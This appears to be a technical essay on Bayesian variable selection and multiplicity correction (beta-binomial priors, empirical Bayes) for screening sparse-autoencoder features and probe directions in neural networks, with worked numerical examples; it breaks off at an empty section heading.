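# Bayesian model selection with multiplicity correction for interpretability features

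## What is being tested, and why screening misleads

Bayesian model selection is a statistical method for choosing among competing explanations of the same data. Each explanation starts with a prior probability, which the analyst updates according to how well the explanation predicted the data. The explanations are often different subsets of a large pool of possible variables. The more variables an analyst tries, the more of them will match the data by chance, a problem statisticians call multiplicity. A multiplicity correction requires stronger evidence as the pool grows.

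Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside neural networks, face an acute form of the problem because they search thousands or even millions of internal quantities for the few that account for one behaviour, such as flattering the user. Two Bayesian methods could help limit false positives in such a search. One is a prior over subsets of variables that becomes stricter as the number of candidates grows, which Scott and Berger (2010) analysed for ordinary regression in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*. The other is a shrinkage prior, which pulls small estimated effects towards zero and leaves large ones mostly alone. Both are well established in statistics, but no published study appears to have applied them together to the internal quantities of neural networks, so the case for doing so rests on theory, related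 methods and worked examples.

### Features and probe directions

When a language network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are the network's activations. Reading them one at a time is unrewarding, on the usual account, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations in a more readable form. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, write it as two steps:

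z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

Here a is the list of activations and z is a much longer list. The function σ sets negative entries to zero, or in some designs keeps only the few largest entries. Training pushes the reconstruction â close to a while keeping nearly all entries of z at zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, and the matching entry of z is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. A direction together with its activation is a feature, and all the features of one SAE form its dictionary.

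Researchers find out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active, since nobody decides this in advance. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) lists examples such as Arabic text, citations in scientific papers and the Byzantine Empire.

To find a probe direction, a researcher instead starts with a known concept, collects texts with and without it, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart by their activations. The classifier's weights are the probe direction, and projecting the activations onto it gives one number per text. A single probe for a question fixed beforehand raises no multiplicity problem, but a researcher who trains probes for hundreds of concepts at every layer and then looks for the ones that track some behaviour has the same problem as the SAE user. From here on, "feature" includes probe directions.

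SAEs have had a mixed record. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B. They conclude that SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts but a good one for discovering unknown ones. If they are right, the best-supported use of an SAE is open-ended search, where multiplicity is most harmful.

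### How a screen runs

In the flattery example, the researcher runs the network on n prompts and gives each response a behaviour score, which is either a number or a yes/no label. For each prompt, the researcher also records the activation of all m features, usually averaged over tokens or reduced to whether the feature was active at all. This gives a table with n rows, m feature columns and one column for the score. For each feature, the researcher then computes its correlation with the score, the difference in its average activation between prompts with and without the behaviour, or the p-value of a test. Finally, the researcher ranks the features by this measure and names the ones at the top.

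These screens are large. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) tests roughly 10,000 SAE concepts at once, with one test per concept, using a method designed for data sets as small as several hundred texts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for the features behind broadly harmful behaviour in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice. It ranked 2.1 million features by the increase in their average activation, kept 1,000, and then cut those to 10 by manipulating each one and observing the output.

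Many screens rank features and do no further testing. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) found modest differences in mean activation between classes, around 0.1 in either direction, spread across many features, and selected two highly discriminative features to interpret. Such a ranking alone does not show how large the top difference would be if no feature carried any signal.

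### The screen as a regression

Scott and Berger's notation fits this table directly. Let Yᵢ be the behaviour score on prompt i and Xᵢⱼ the activation of feature j on that prompt. Then

Yᵢ = α + β₁Xᵢ₁ + β₂Xᵢ₂ + … + βₘXᵢₘ + εᵢ

where α is an intercept, βⱼ is the coefficient of feature j, and εᵢ is normally distributed noise, independent from prompt to prompt. (For a yes/no label, logistic regression is the better tool, though the logic of selection stays the same.) The researcher believes that most of the βⱼ are zero and wants to know which are not. A candidate model is one answer to that question: it includes k of the m features and fixes the other coefficients at zero. A string γ of m zeros and ones records which features are in.

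Each of the m features is either in or out of the regression, so there are 2ᵐ candidate models. Ten features give 1,024. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used an SAE with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. With that many features, the number of candidate models has 9,865 digits. There are also eight times as many features as sentences, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well and ordinary least squares cannot estimate the full regression. Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active features before applying knockoffs, a method that uses artificial decoy features to limit false selections.

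The independence assumption is also questionable. Four hundred prompts written from ten templates carry less information than four hundred unrelated ones, so a regression that treats them as unrelated will give overconfident results even when it tests only one feature.

### Three meanings of "explains"

A researcher who reports that a feature explains flattery could mean that the feature predicts it, that is, that feature activation and behaviour score rise and fall together. A correlation or a difference in means is enough to establish this. This is the marginal reading, and most rankings measure it.

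The researcher could also mean that the feature helps predict flattery even when the other features are known. This conditional reading corresponds to βⱼ ≠ 0 in the regression above.

A feature's marginal correlation with the score can differ greatly from its coefficient in the joint regression. Suppose feature A has a correlation of 0.5 with the score, feature B has a correlation of 0.8 with A, and B has no link to the score except through A. B will then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with the score. With 400 prompts that is more than eight standard errors from zero, so B will sit near the top of any ranking by marginal correlation, although its joint coefficient is exactly zero. No multiplicity correction to the marginal tests will remove B, because its marginal correlation is real. A one-at-a-time screen can also miss a feature whose joint coefficient is not zero. If all three variables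 have unit variance and the true coefficients are 0.5 for A and −0.4 for B, the marginal correlation of B with the score is −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.

On the third reading, changing the feature changes the behaviour. Researchers test this by ablation, which sets the feature's activation to zero or to some reference value, or by steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the network's activations. The resulting change in output is the intervention effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that how well a feature predicts behaviour does not in general determine this effect. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists among its limitations that its feature rankings indicate only correlation with the network's predictions.

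A single project can involve all three. Feldman and colleagues first ranked features by the difference in standardised activation between two classes of text, which is a marginal comparison. They kept between 16 and 256 of these features and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that drives weak coefficients to zero, which is a conditional analysis. They then chose by hand among the features that consistently ranked high and used the chosen features to steer the network.

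Bayesian variable selection addresses the conditional question. A high posterior probability that βⱼ is not zero means that feature j helps to predict the score alongside the other screened features, but it does not show what effect intervening on feature j would have.

### How many hits chance provides

A test at the 0.05 level flags an irrelevant feature one time in twenty, so testing m irrelevant features produces 0.05 × m false positives on average. For 20 tests, the expected number is one. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, gives the probability of at least one as about 0.64 if the tests are independent. The expected number rises to three for 60 tests, the case in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), and to 1,638 for 32,768 irrelevant features.

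If the features were independent, the count would fall between about 1,560 and 1,720 in 95 screens out of 100. SAE features are correlated, so although the average stays at 1,638, the count varies more from one data set to the next, and an unlucky screen could return far more.

Most hits can be false even when some features do predict the score. If 50 of the 32,768 features predict it and the tests catch every one, the researcher has about 1,686 hits, of which 97 per cent are false.

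Looking only at the top-ranked feature does not solve the problem either. Among 32,768 independent noise features, the largest correlation will typically lie a little over four standard errors from zero. On 300 prompts, that means a correlation of about 0.24 with a nominal p-value of about 0.00003. This would be excellent evidence for a single feature chosen in advance, but noise alone typically produces it in a screen this large. The top feature's estimated effect is also too large, because the feature ranked first partly by chance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* recommends confirming the size of selected effects in new data or shrinking them. Shrinkage priors on the coefficients address this overestimation.

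### A network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this on a real architecture. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without correcting for the number of brain regions they tested, they found regions whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs.

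The interpretability version uses BERT, a widely studied language network, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then reduced each layer to its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and correlated every component at every layer with the positive or negative label of the review. Although the network had never been trained, a number of layer-component pairs had p-values below 0.05. A simple probe on the same activations also reached better-than-trivial accuracy on held-out sentences.

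This screen tested principal components, so the result is not direct evidence about SAE features, although the paper cites other work in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in random networks. The researchers deliberately applied no multiplicity correction. They expect a standard one (Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg) to remove the correlations, and they call this case "the easy one".

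Their harder case shows an error that no multiplicity correction can catch. They used 1,000 IMDb sentences to train sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT and of 100 randomly re-initialised copies. Every trained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The likely reason, which the paper gives for a parallel test on parts of speech, is that a random network still passes along information about which words it received, and words like "awful" go with bad reviews whatever the weights are. This correlation reveals nothing about what the network learned, but it is real, so it would survive even a strict multiplicity correction, which guards only against chance findings. Detecting the error requires a comparison with a randomised network.

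### The vocabulary, on two features

The standard corrections limit one of two error rates. Suppose a study screens two features, A and B, of which only A matters, and is repeated 100 times. In 90 repeats the procedure reports A alone, and in 10 it reports both A and B. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding, here 10 per cent. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among those reported. That share is zero in 90 repeats and one half in the other 10, so the FDR is 5 per cent. Bonferroni's method limits the familywise error rate by dividing the test level by the number of features tested. With 32,768 features and a test level of 0.05, a p-value must be below about 0.0000015. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the FDR and is more lenient, because its threshold loosens as the number of small p-values grows.

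Both rates describe how a procedure performs over many repetitions. A Bayesian analysis instead assigns probabilities to the candidate models given the one observed data set. Two features give four candidate models. The Bayes factors in this table are invented for illustration.

| Candidate model | Features included | Prior probability | Bayes factor against M₀ | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
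| M₀ | none | 0.25 | 1 | 0.025 |
| M_A | A | 0.25 | 20 | 0.500 |
| M_B | B | 0.25 | 4 | 0.100 |
| M_AB | A and B | 0.25 | 15 | 0.375 |

The third column is the model prior, the probability of each candidate model before the researcher sees the data. The fourth column depends on marginal likelihoods. A candidate model such as M_A does not fix the size of A's coefficient, so it needs a second prior, over that coefficient's possible values. The model's marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over this coefficient prior. A Bayes factor is the ratio of two candidate models' marginal likelihoods. Here the Bayes factor for M_A against M₀ is 20, which means the observed scores are 20 times as probable under M_A as under M₀.

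Averaging over the prior penalizes vague priors. If the prior on A's coefficient puts half its weight on a value that makes the data 39 times as probable as M₀ does, and half on a value that does no better than M₀, the Bayes factor is (39 + 1)/2 = 20. If the prior is instead spread evenly over four values, three of them no better than M₀, the Bayes factor drops to (39 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 10.5. Extra coefficients are penalized in the same way. M_AB can always fit the observed scores at least as closely as M_A, but its marginal likelihood is lower here because its prior spreads weight over many values of B's coefficient that predict the scores badly.

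van den Bergh, Clyde and colleagues (2021), in *A tutorial on Bayesian multi-model linear regression with BAS and JASP*, give the updating rule in terms of odds, meaning the ratio of two models' probabilities:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

M_A and M₀ have prior odds of 1 to 1, so their posterior odds are 20 to 1. The last column of the table is each prior probability times its Bayes factor, divided by 10, the sum of the four products.

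With thousands of features, no single candidate model is likely to hold much posterior probability, so the useful summary is each feature's posterior inclusion probability (PIP), the total posterior probability of the candidate models that contain it. For A it is 0.500 + 0.375 = 0.875, and for B it is 0.100 + 0.375 = 0.475. A common rule reports the features whose PIP is at least one half, which here selects only A. On its own, B is favored over M₀ by 4 to 1, so it would look mildly promising in a one-at-a-time screen. But adding B to a model that already contains A lowers the Bayes factor over M₀ from 20 to 15.

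If the priors are sound, a researcher who reports A has a 12.5 per cent chance of being wrong. But the equal prior probabilities in the table imply that each feature has an even chance of mattering, which few people would believe about an arbitrary feature from an SAE dictionary.

That prior is also exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels A and B leaves it unchanged, and this property is easier to defend at the start of a search. Exchangeability requires M_A and M_B to have the same prior probability, but it does not determine how M₀ or M_AB should compare with them. A researcher who gave each feature a 10 per cent chance of mattering, independently of the other, would assign 0.81 to M₀, 0.09 each to M_A and M_B, and 0.01 to M_AB. This prior is exchangeable too, but with the same four Bayes factors, the PIP of A falls from 0.875 to 0.625 and that of B from 0.475 to 0.16.

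## How a prior over feature subsets corrects for screening

Changing the model prior lowered both PIPs in the two-feature example, and a multiplicity correction also works through the prior. But for a multiplicity correction, the prior must become stricter as the researcher screens more features, and neither prior in that example does so.

### Why Bayes factors are not enough

The Bayes factor of 20 for M_A against M₀ depends only on the behaviour scores and the activations of feature A. If the researcher records 32,766 more features, neither marginal likelihood changes, so the Bayes factor is still 20. Scott and Berger conclude that Bayes factors between fixed candidate models cannot limit the number of false positives as m grows.

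Marginal likelihoods include a penalty for complexity, which statisticians call the Ockham's-razor effect, but this penalty does not depend on how many features were screened. Under Zellner's g-prior, a standard coefficient prior, with its conventional setting, adding a feature that does not improve the fit divides the marginal likelihood by √(n + 1). For n = 400 prompts, that is a factor of about 20, whether the feature is one of ten candidates or one of a million.

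A noise feature usually improves the fit a little by luck. On 400 prompts, a correlation of about 0.12 with the score is enough to cancel the penalty, and roughly 1.4 per cent of noise features reach that correlation. If a researcher tests each noise feature alone against M₀, starting from even odds, about 14 out of 1,000 will come out more probable than not under the g-prior formula, and about 470 out of 32,768.

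The remaining component is the prior probability of each candidate model. *Lecture 4*, a set of slides on multiplicity (Berger, 2012), isolates its effect with a search for a particle signal across 1,000 energy channels. One channel shows a reading three standard errors above zero and the rest contain noise. Tested alone with even prior odds, that channel has a 96 per cent probability of holding the signal. If the physicist instead knows that exactly one of the 1,000 channels holds the signal and gives each a prior probability of 1/1,000, the probability drops to 1.9 per cent. A reading of four standard errors would raise it to 38 per cent, and a reading of five would raise it to 94 per cent.

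### Equal probability for every subset

Berger's physicist gave every hypothesis the same probability, and that was enough to correct for the search. Equal probabilities fail in a feature screen, because any subset of the features might be the right one. Giving each of the 2ᵐ candidate models the same probability means including each feature independently with probability 1/2. The number of features in the model then has mean m/2 and standard deviation √m/2.

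For 32,768 features, the mean is 16,384 and the standard deviation is about 90. A researcher who adopts this prior is 95 per cent sure, before looking at any prompts, that between about 16,200 and 16,560 features help to predict flattery. The prior probability that none does is 1/2³²⁷⁶⁸. The prior is not neutral about how many features help, even though it treats all subsets alike, because almost all subsets contain about half the features.

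A uniform prior over subsets fails to correct for screening most clearly when the features are uncorrelated, because the analysis then behaves like m separate tests, each starting from even odds. A feature with a Bayes factor of 20 gets a posterior inclusion probability (PIP) of 20/21, or about 0.95, no matter how many other features the researcher tested.

Lowering the fixed probability raises the Bayes factor a feature needs, but this threshold doesn't depend on m. At 10 per cent per feature, the expected number of relevant features under the prior is 3,277 out of 32,768, and a feature needs a Bayes factor above 9 to reach a PIP of one half. Fewer noise features pass this threshold, but their number still grows in proportion to m. A researcher could set the probability by hand for each screen, for instance at 5/m if there were good reason to expect about five relevant features, but usually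 there is no such reason.

### Leaving the inclusion probability unknown

The standard alternative is to admit ignorance of the inclusion probability and let the data inform it. Call it p, and suppose that it is the same for every feature. If p were known, a particular candidate model with k features would have the prior probability pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ. Since it is not known, the researcher treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is the Beta(1,1) distribution, and averages over them:

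P(M) = ∫₀¹ pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ dp = k!(m − k)!/(m + 1)! = 1/[(m + 1)·C(m,k)]

Here C(m,k) is the number of different subsets of size k. This is the beta-binomial(1,1) prior.

The result also follows without calculus. Suppose we draw m + 1 random numbers between 0 and 1. We call the first p, assign one of the others to each feature, and include a feature if its number is below p. The number of included features then depends only on p's rank among the m + 1 numbers. Every rank is equally likely, so each size from 0 to m has probability 1/(m + 1). The procedure treats all features alike, so the C(m,k) subsets of size k share that probability equally.

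Scott and Berger credit Harold Jeffreys's 1939 work with the idea of assigning a probability to each subset size and splitting it evenly among the subsets of that size. This prior is now the default in at least one software package, *BayesVarSel* (Garcia-Donato and Forte, 2018).

With two features, the prior gives 1/3 to M₀, 1/6 each to M_A and M_B, and 1/3 to M_AB. The table below uses this prior with the invented Bayes factors from the earlier example, then adds useless features. Each useless feature leaves the fit unchanged, so including it in any candidate model divides that model's marginal likelihood by 20.

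| Features screened | PIP of A, all subsets equal | PIP of B, all subsets equal | PIP of A, beta-binomial | PIP of B, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.475 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.875 | 0.475 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.875 | 0.475 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.475 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

Nothing about A or B changes from row to row. Their PIPs stay the same under equal probabilities, but under the beta-binomial prior A's PIP falls from high to negligible.

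In the first row, B has a higher probability under the supposedly stricter prior because only two features were screened, and the good evidence that A matters is also evidence that p is high. Irrelevant features have the opposite effect. *Lecture 15*, from a university course on Bayesian statistics, works out the extreme case: if all the other m − 1 features are known to be irrelevant, the probability that the last one matters is 1/(m + 1), before considering the evidence for that feature. In a screen of 32,768 features, that is 1 in 32,769.

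A prior fixed in advance can still adapt to the data after p has been averaged out, because the formula contains a penalty for each model size. The data determine which sizes of candidate model fit well, and therefore which penalty matters.

### The penalty for one more feature

Take a candidate model with k features and a larger one that contains the same features plus one more, named in advance. The prior odds in favour of the smaller model are

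C(m,k+1)/C(m,k) = (m − k)/(k + 1)

For the first of 30 variables this is 30/1, and for the tenth (k = 9) it is 21/10, which match the figures Scott and Berger report. With 60 variables, it is 60/1 for the first. For the tenth, the formula gives 51/10, or 5.1, though Scott and Berger put it at about four to one.

| Feature added to the model | Prior odds against, m = 30 | Prior odds against, m = 32,768 |
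|---|---|---|
| first | 30 | 32,768 |
| second | 14.5 | 16,384 |
| tenth | 2.1 | 3,276 |

In the larger screen, a Bayes factor of 20 for one feature over M₀ leaves posterior odds of about 1,638 to 1 against the feature. The feature needs a Bayes factor above 32,768 to become more probable than M₀.

The prior gives size 0 and size 1 the same total probability, so "no feature matters" and "exactly one feature matters, whichever it is" are equally likely a priori. A named feature is penalized by a factor of 32,768 because the prior divides the size-1 probability equally among 32,768 features.

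The penalty shrinks as the model grows, and once half the features are in, it becomes what Scott and Berger call a "multiplicity advantage". They also point out that every feature has a prior inclusion probability of one half under the beta-binomial(1,1) prior, as it does when all subsets are equally likely. The two priors differ only in that the beta-binomial gives all features a shared, unknown inclusion rate, whereas the uniform prior includes each feature independently. For an SAE screen, the beta-binomial(1,1) prior still puts half its weight on models with more than 16,000 features. *On the Choice of Model Space Priors and Multiplicity Control* (Ghosh, 2025) and *Bayesian Multiplicity Correction in the Probabilistic Forward Stepwise Framework* (2026) examine stricter priors that move that weight towards small models.

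### False positives avoided, true signals lost

To illustrate the correction, Scott and Berger simulated 100 independent variables. Ten affected the outcome, with coefficients from 0.07 to 1.08 in absolute value, and 90 were noise. They analysed the ten real variables with 1, 10, 40 or all 90 noise variables, and counted any noise variable with a PIP of at least one half as a false positive. The table gives the PIPs of five of the real variables, to the three decimals Berger printed.

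| True coefficient | Equal, 1 noise variable | Equal, 10 | Equal, 40 | Equal, 90 | Beta-binomial, 1 noise variable | Beta-binomial, 10 | Beta-binomial, 40 | Beta-binomial, 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.63 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.921 | 0.734 |
| −0.51 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.948 | 0.710 | 0.345 |
| +0.41 | 0.927 | 0.912 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.969 | 0.861 | 0.567 | 0.222 |
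| +0.35 | 0.773 | 0.771 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.686 | 0.307 | 0.057 |
| −0.30 | 0.292 | 0.289 | 0.288 | 0.127 | 0.552 | 0.248 | 0.041 | 0.008 |
| **False positives** | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the multiplicity correction, false positives rise roughly in proportion to the number of noise variables, but the correction keeps them at zero or one. The three strongest signals, with coefficients of 0.74 and above, have posterior inclusion probabilities of at least 0.98 throughout.

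The correction makes weaker real signals harder to detect. As the number of noise variables rises from 1 to 90, the PIP of the variable with coefficient +0.41 falls from 0.97 to 0.22, even though its effect is real throughout. With all 90 present, the uncorrected analysis selects seven real variables and ten false ones, while the corrected analysis selects four real variables and no false ones. A researcher who reports features as findings would surely prefer the corrected list, but one who is choosing candidates for easy follow-up tests might prefer the uncorrected list.

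Most of that loss would occur under any prior that accurately reflected how few of the variables are real. Scott and Berger also ran an "oracle" analysis that set p to the true share of real variables. With 90 noise variables, it gave the +0.41 signal a PIP of only 0.35. When nine in ten variables are noise, evidence of that strength leaves it uncertain whether the signal is real, even if the analyst knows the proportion.

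In the uncorrected analysis, adding noise variables also inflates the inclusion probability of the +0.35 signal, from 0.77 to 0.999. The probable cause is overfitting. Models with many noise variables leave small residuals, which make other variables look more significant than they are.

These results come from one simulated data set of only 100 variables. An earlier paper by Scott and Berger, *An Exploration of Aspects of Bayesian Multiple Testing* (2006), works at a larger scale. Its motivating problem was to find which of several thousand genes respond to a stimulus, a screen much like the SAE user's. Berger's slides present the approach for simple means instead of regression coefficients, again with a uniform prior on the shared probability. They mix ten signals, between 2.4 and 8.5 standard errors from zero, with up to 5,000 noise observations.

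A signal at 3.3 standard errors has a posterior probability of being real of 0.99 among 10 noise observations, 0.67 among 500 and 0.16 among 5,000. Signals at 4.8 standard errors or more never drop below 0.98. With 10, 50, 500 and 5,000 noise observations, the number of them with a probability above 0.6 is 1, 0, 2 and 1, respectively. The slides also state a theorem that if nothing is real, the expected number of such false positives stays bounded however many tests there are. This guarantee is weaker than Bonferroni's, which fixes the expected number at the chosen level, such as 0.05.

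Real data show the same pattern, though it is less certain which prior gives the right answer. Scott and Berger applied both priors to ozone levels outside Los Angeles, using ten atmospheric variables along with their squares and pairwise products, 65 terms in all. The correction lowered the PIP of the first variable from 0.83 to 0.42 and that of the fifth from 0.33 to 0.06. In their table, the PIP of the product of the seventh and tenth variables rises from 0.71 to 0.86, although they describe every variable as less impressive after the correction. The terms are correlated, so this PIP may have risen because the PIPs of terms carrying the same signal fell.

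Feldkircher, Prostmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Which Text Matters*, used a Beta(1,1) prior of this kind on variables more like SAE features, since they too are built from text and overlap in meaning. They asked which of 45 measures of tone, readability and length in 224 European Central Bank press conferences track forecasters' inflation expectations. The analysis kept two of the five measures related to tone. Because nobody knows which measures truly matter, this sparse result cannot show that the analysis was right to discard the others.

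### The empirical-Bayes shortcut

Instead of averaging over p, many analysts estimate it. They choose the value p̂ that makes the observed data most probable, summed over all candidate models, and then treat it as known. This method, called empirical Bayes, corrects for multiplicity because p̂ falls towards zero when there are a few real features among many useless ones. In the simulation with 90 noise variables, it selected the same four real variables as the fully Bayesian analysis.

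Estimating p by maximizing the probability of the data can also break down completely. For any value of p, that probability is a weighted average of the candidate models' marginal likelihoods, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If M₀, the model with no features, has the strictly largest marginal likelihood, the average reaches that maximum only when M₀ has all the weight, which happens only at p = 0. The estimate is then p̂ = 0, and every other candidate model gets a posterior probability of exactly zero. If the full model has the strictly largest marginal likelihood, the same argument gives p̂ = 1 and certainty that every feature matters.

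Empirical Bayes gives every feature a PIP of zero when M₀ has the highest marginal likelihood, even if its lead is small. For example, if two features have Bayes factors against M₀ of 0.9 for each alone and 0.8 for both together, the data barely distinguish the four candidate models. The beta-binomial prior then gives each feature a PIP of 0.46, while empirical Bayes gives each a PIP of zero.

The condition in this proof is sufficient but not necessary, so collapse can also occur when it fails. In the earlier table, the Bayes factors were 1, 20, 4 and 15. The quantity to maximize is therefore (1 − p)² + 24p(1 − p) + 15p², which simplifies to 1 + 22p − 8p² and increases from p = 0 to p = 1. So p̂ = 1, and empirical Bayes assigns M_AB a posterior probability of 1 even though M_A, with a Bayes factor of 20, predicted the data better.

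To check how often this happens, Scott and Berger simulated 75,000 data sets at each of four sample sizes, with 14 variables and a true p drawn at random. The estimate collapsed to 0 or 1 in 16 per cent of cases with 16 observations and in almost 15 per cent with 60. *Bayesian Adjustment for Multiplicity* (Berger and Scott, 2009) reports 14.7 per cent with 120 observations in a smaller simulation, so more data hardly help. Collapse to zero was frequent when the true p was 0.1, which is a concern for screening SAE features, where the relevant share is probably far smaller. However, thousands of features provide more information about p than 14 do, and a few overwhelming signals would rule out p̂ = 0.

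*Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* (2025) lists three fixes for the problem: forbidding the extreme values, adding a mild prior that discourages them, or stopping the maximization early. The prior it proposes keeps inclusion probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 with at least 95 per cent probability. That range would need adjusting for an SAE with 32,768 features, since an inclusion probability of 0.001 already implies about 33 relevant features. The same problem can affect scale estimates. *Bayesian Global-Local Regularization* (2025) proves for a simple shrinkage prior that the estimated scale is exactly zero whenever the total squared signal is no larger than noise alone would produce on average.

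Empirical Bayes also saves little computation compared with the beta-binomial prior. As Berger notes, the prior's probabilities come from a closed formula that the analyst can compute in advance. Searching the candidate models takes the most computation, and empirical Bayes requires that search too.

### Summing over subsets of neurons

Interpretability already has a method that averages over subsets of a network's internal units. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) uses it to look for the neurons of multilingual BERT that encode grammatical properties, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The network represents each word by 768 numbers, one per neuron. A probe predicts the property from only the neurons in some subset C, with the others set to zero.

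Training a separate probe for every subset would take 2⁷⁶⁸ probes. Even a greedy search, which adds the most helpful neuron at each step, would require more than 37,000 to reach 50 neurons. Stańczak and colleagues instead trained one set of probe weights to work for all subsets, by treating the subset as an unobserved variable and summing over it:

P(label | activations) = Σ_C P(label | activations, C) · P(C)

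The sum has far too many terms to compute, so they replaced it with a lower bound that depends on a second distribution over subsets. They adjusted this distribution during training and drew five subsets from it at a time. After training, they ran the greedy search with the shared weights. On 29 combinations of language and property, the method generally extracted more information from a given subset than an ordinary linear probe did. With ten neurons, its two variants beat the linear probe in 95 and 99 per cent of comparisons.

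For P(C) they chose a uniform prior over subsets, which they call non-informative, while noting that other choices are possible. With 768 neurons, the expected number of relevant neurons under this prior is 384, with a standard deviation of 13.9, so about 95 per cent of the probability is on subsets of roughly 357 to 411 neurons. Subsets of 50 neurons or fewer have a combined probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵². Under a beta-binomial(1,1) prior, their combined probability would be 51/769, or 6.6 per cent, and the empty subset would be 768 times as probable as any given single-neuron subset, whereas the two are equally probable under the uniform prior.

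One of the variants resembles the beta-binomial prior because it draws a subset size uniformly and then a subset of that size, but it does this in the distribution that approximates the posterior. The distribution of subset sizes therefore stays fixed regardless of the data, so the approximation can never concentrate on small subsets.

None of this defeats the method's purpose, which was to compare subsets with little computation, not to decide how many neurons matter. It becomes a problem when a reader treats the selected neurons as discoveries. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) applied the same probe and the same uniform prior to 43 languages and kept the top 50 neurons for each grammatical category in each language. They then tested whether the lists for different languages overlapped more than chance would allow, and applied the Holm–Bonferroni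 correction, a refinement of Bonferroni's, to those tests. That correction covers the claims about overlap but not the choice of neurons, and the search returns 50 neurons even for a property the network does not encode.

A beta-binomial prior alone would not fix this. The probe sums over subsets separately for each word, whereas variable selection in Scott and Berger's sense means finding one subset for the whole data set. A corrected version would have to use the same subset for all the words and let the search stop at any subset size, including zero.

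## How strong the correction should be

The beta-binomial(1,1) prior makes every model size equally likely. In a screen of 32,768 features, it gives the hypothesis that no feature matters a probability of about 0.00003, the same as all the one-feature models combined. A researcher who adopts this prior to avoid false positives is 99.997 per cent sure, before seeing any data, that at least one feature in the dictionary predicts the behaviour.

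Statisticians disagree about how strict the prior should be. Some want priors that give a fixed probability to the hypothesis that no feature matters, however many features are screened. Others agree that the beta-binomial(1,1) prior gives too much probability to models with many features, but think these replacements are too strict to use as defaults.

### What the tiny null probability does

A uniform prior on model size does little harm among small candidate models, because the posterior depends on the relative prior weights of neighbouring sizes. If a researcher has 400 prompts and no feature improves the fit, each added feature divides the marginal likelihood by about 20. Sizes 0, 1 and 2 then have posterior weights of 1, 1/20 and 1/400, and the null model has a posterior probability of 0.95.

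Models with at least as many coefficients as prompts cause the problem, because they fit the data perfectly whatever their features are. *The matryoshka doll prior* (Womack, Taylor-Rodríguez and Fuentes, 2025) uses an extended g-prior that gives every such model a Bayes factor of exactly 1 against the null. With 400 prompts, these are the models with 399 or more features, and beta-binomial(1,1) gives them 98.8 per cent of the prior probability. On uninformative data they would together outweigh the null by about 32,000 to 1. They contain half the dictionary on average, so every feature would get a PIP of about 0.51 and pass the usual threshold. A single real feature would need a Bayes factor of about a billion to overcome them, instead of 32,768.

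The simplest remedy is to limit the size of the candidate models. *Concentration of posterior probabilities and normalized L0 criteria in regression* (Rossell, 2018) assumes such a limit. Limiting models to 100 features raises the null's prior probability to 1/101 and leaves the odds between the permitted models unchanged.

The prior also affects whether we conclude that anything in the dictionary predicts the behaviour. In a genetics paper, *Bayesian model search and multilevel inference for SNP association studies*, Wilson, Iversen and colleagues (2010) compared "at least one DNA variant is linked to the disease" with "none is". They used a global Bayes factor, which averages the Bayes factors of all the non-null models, weighted by their prior probabilities. If one SAE feature has a Bayes factor of a million on its own, its one-feature model adds only 0.001 to this average under beta-binomial(1,1),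 because nearly all the prior weight is on very large models, but adds 15 under the prior associated with Wilson and colleagues.

Their data came from an ovarian cancer study that measured 1,536 variants in 2,129 women. Testing the variants one at a time with standard corrections flagged none of them. The Bayesian method flagged ten, and an outside consortium had confirmed one of them by the time of publication. In simulations, the Bayesian method also found more real associations than simpler procedures, with a modest rise in false discoveries.

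### The stricter priors

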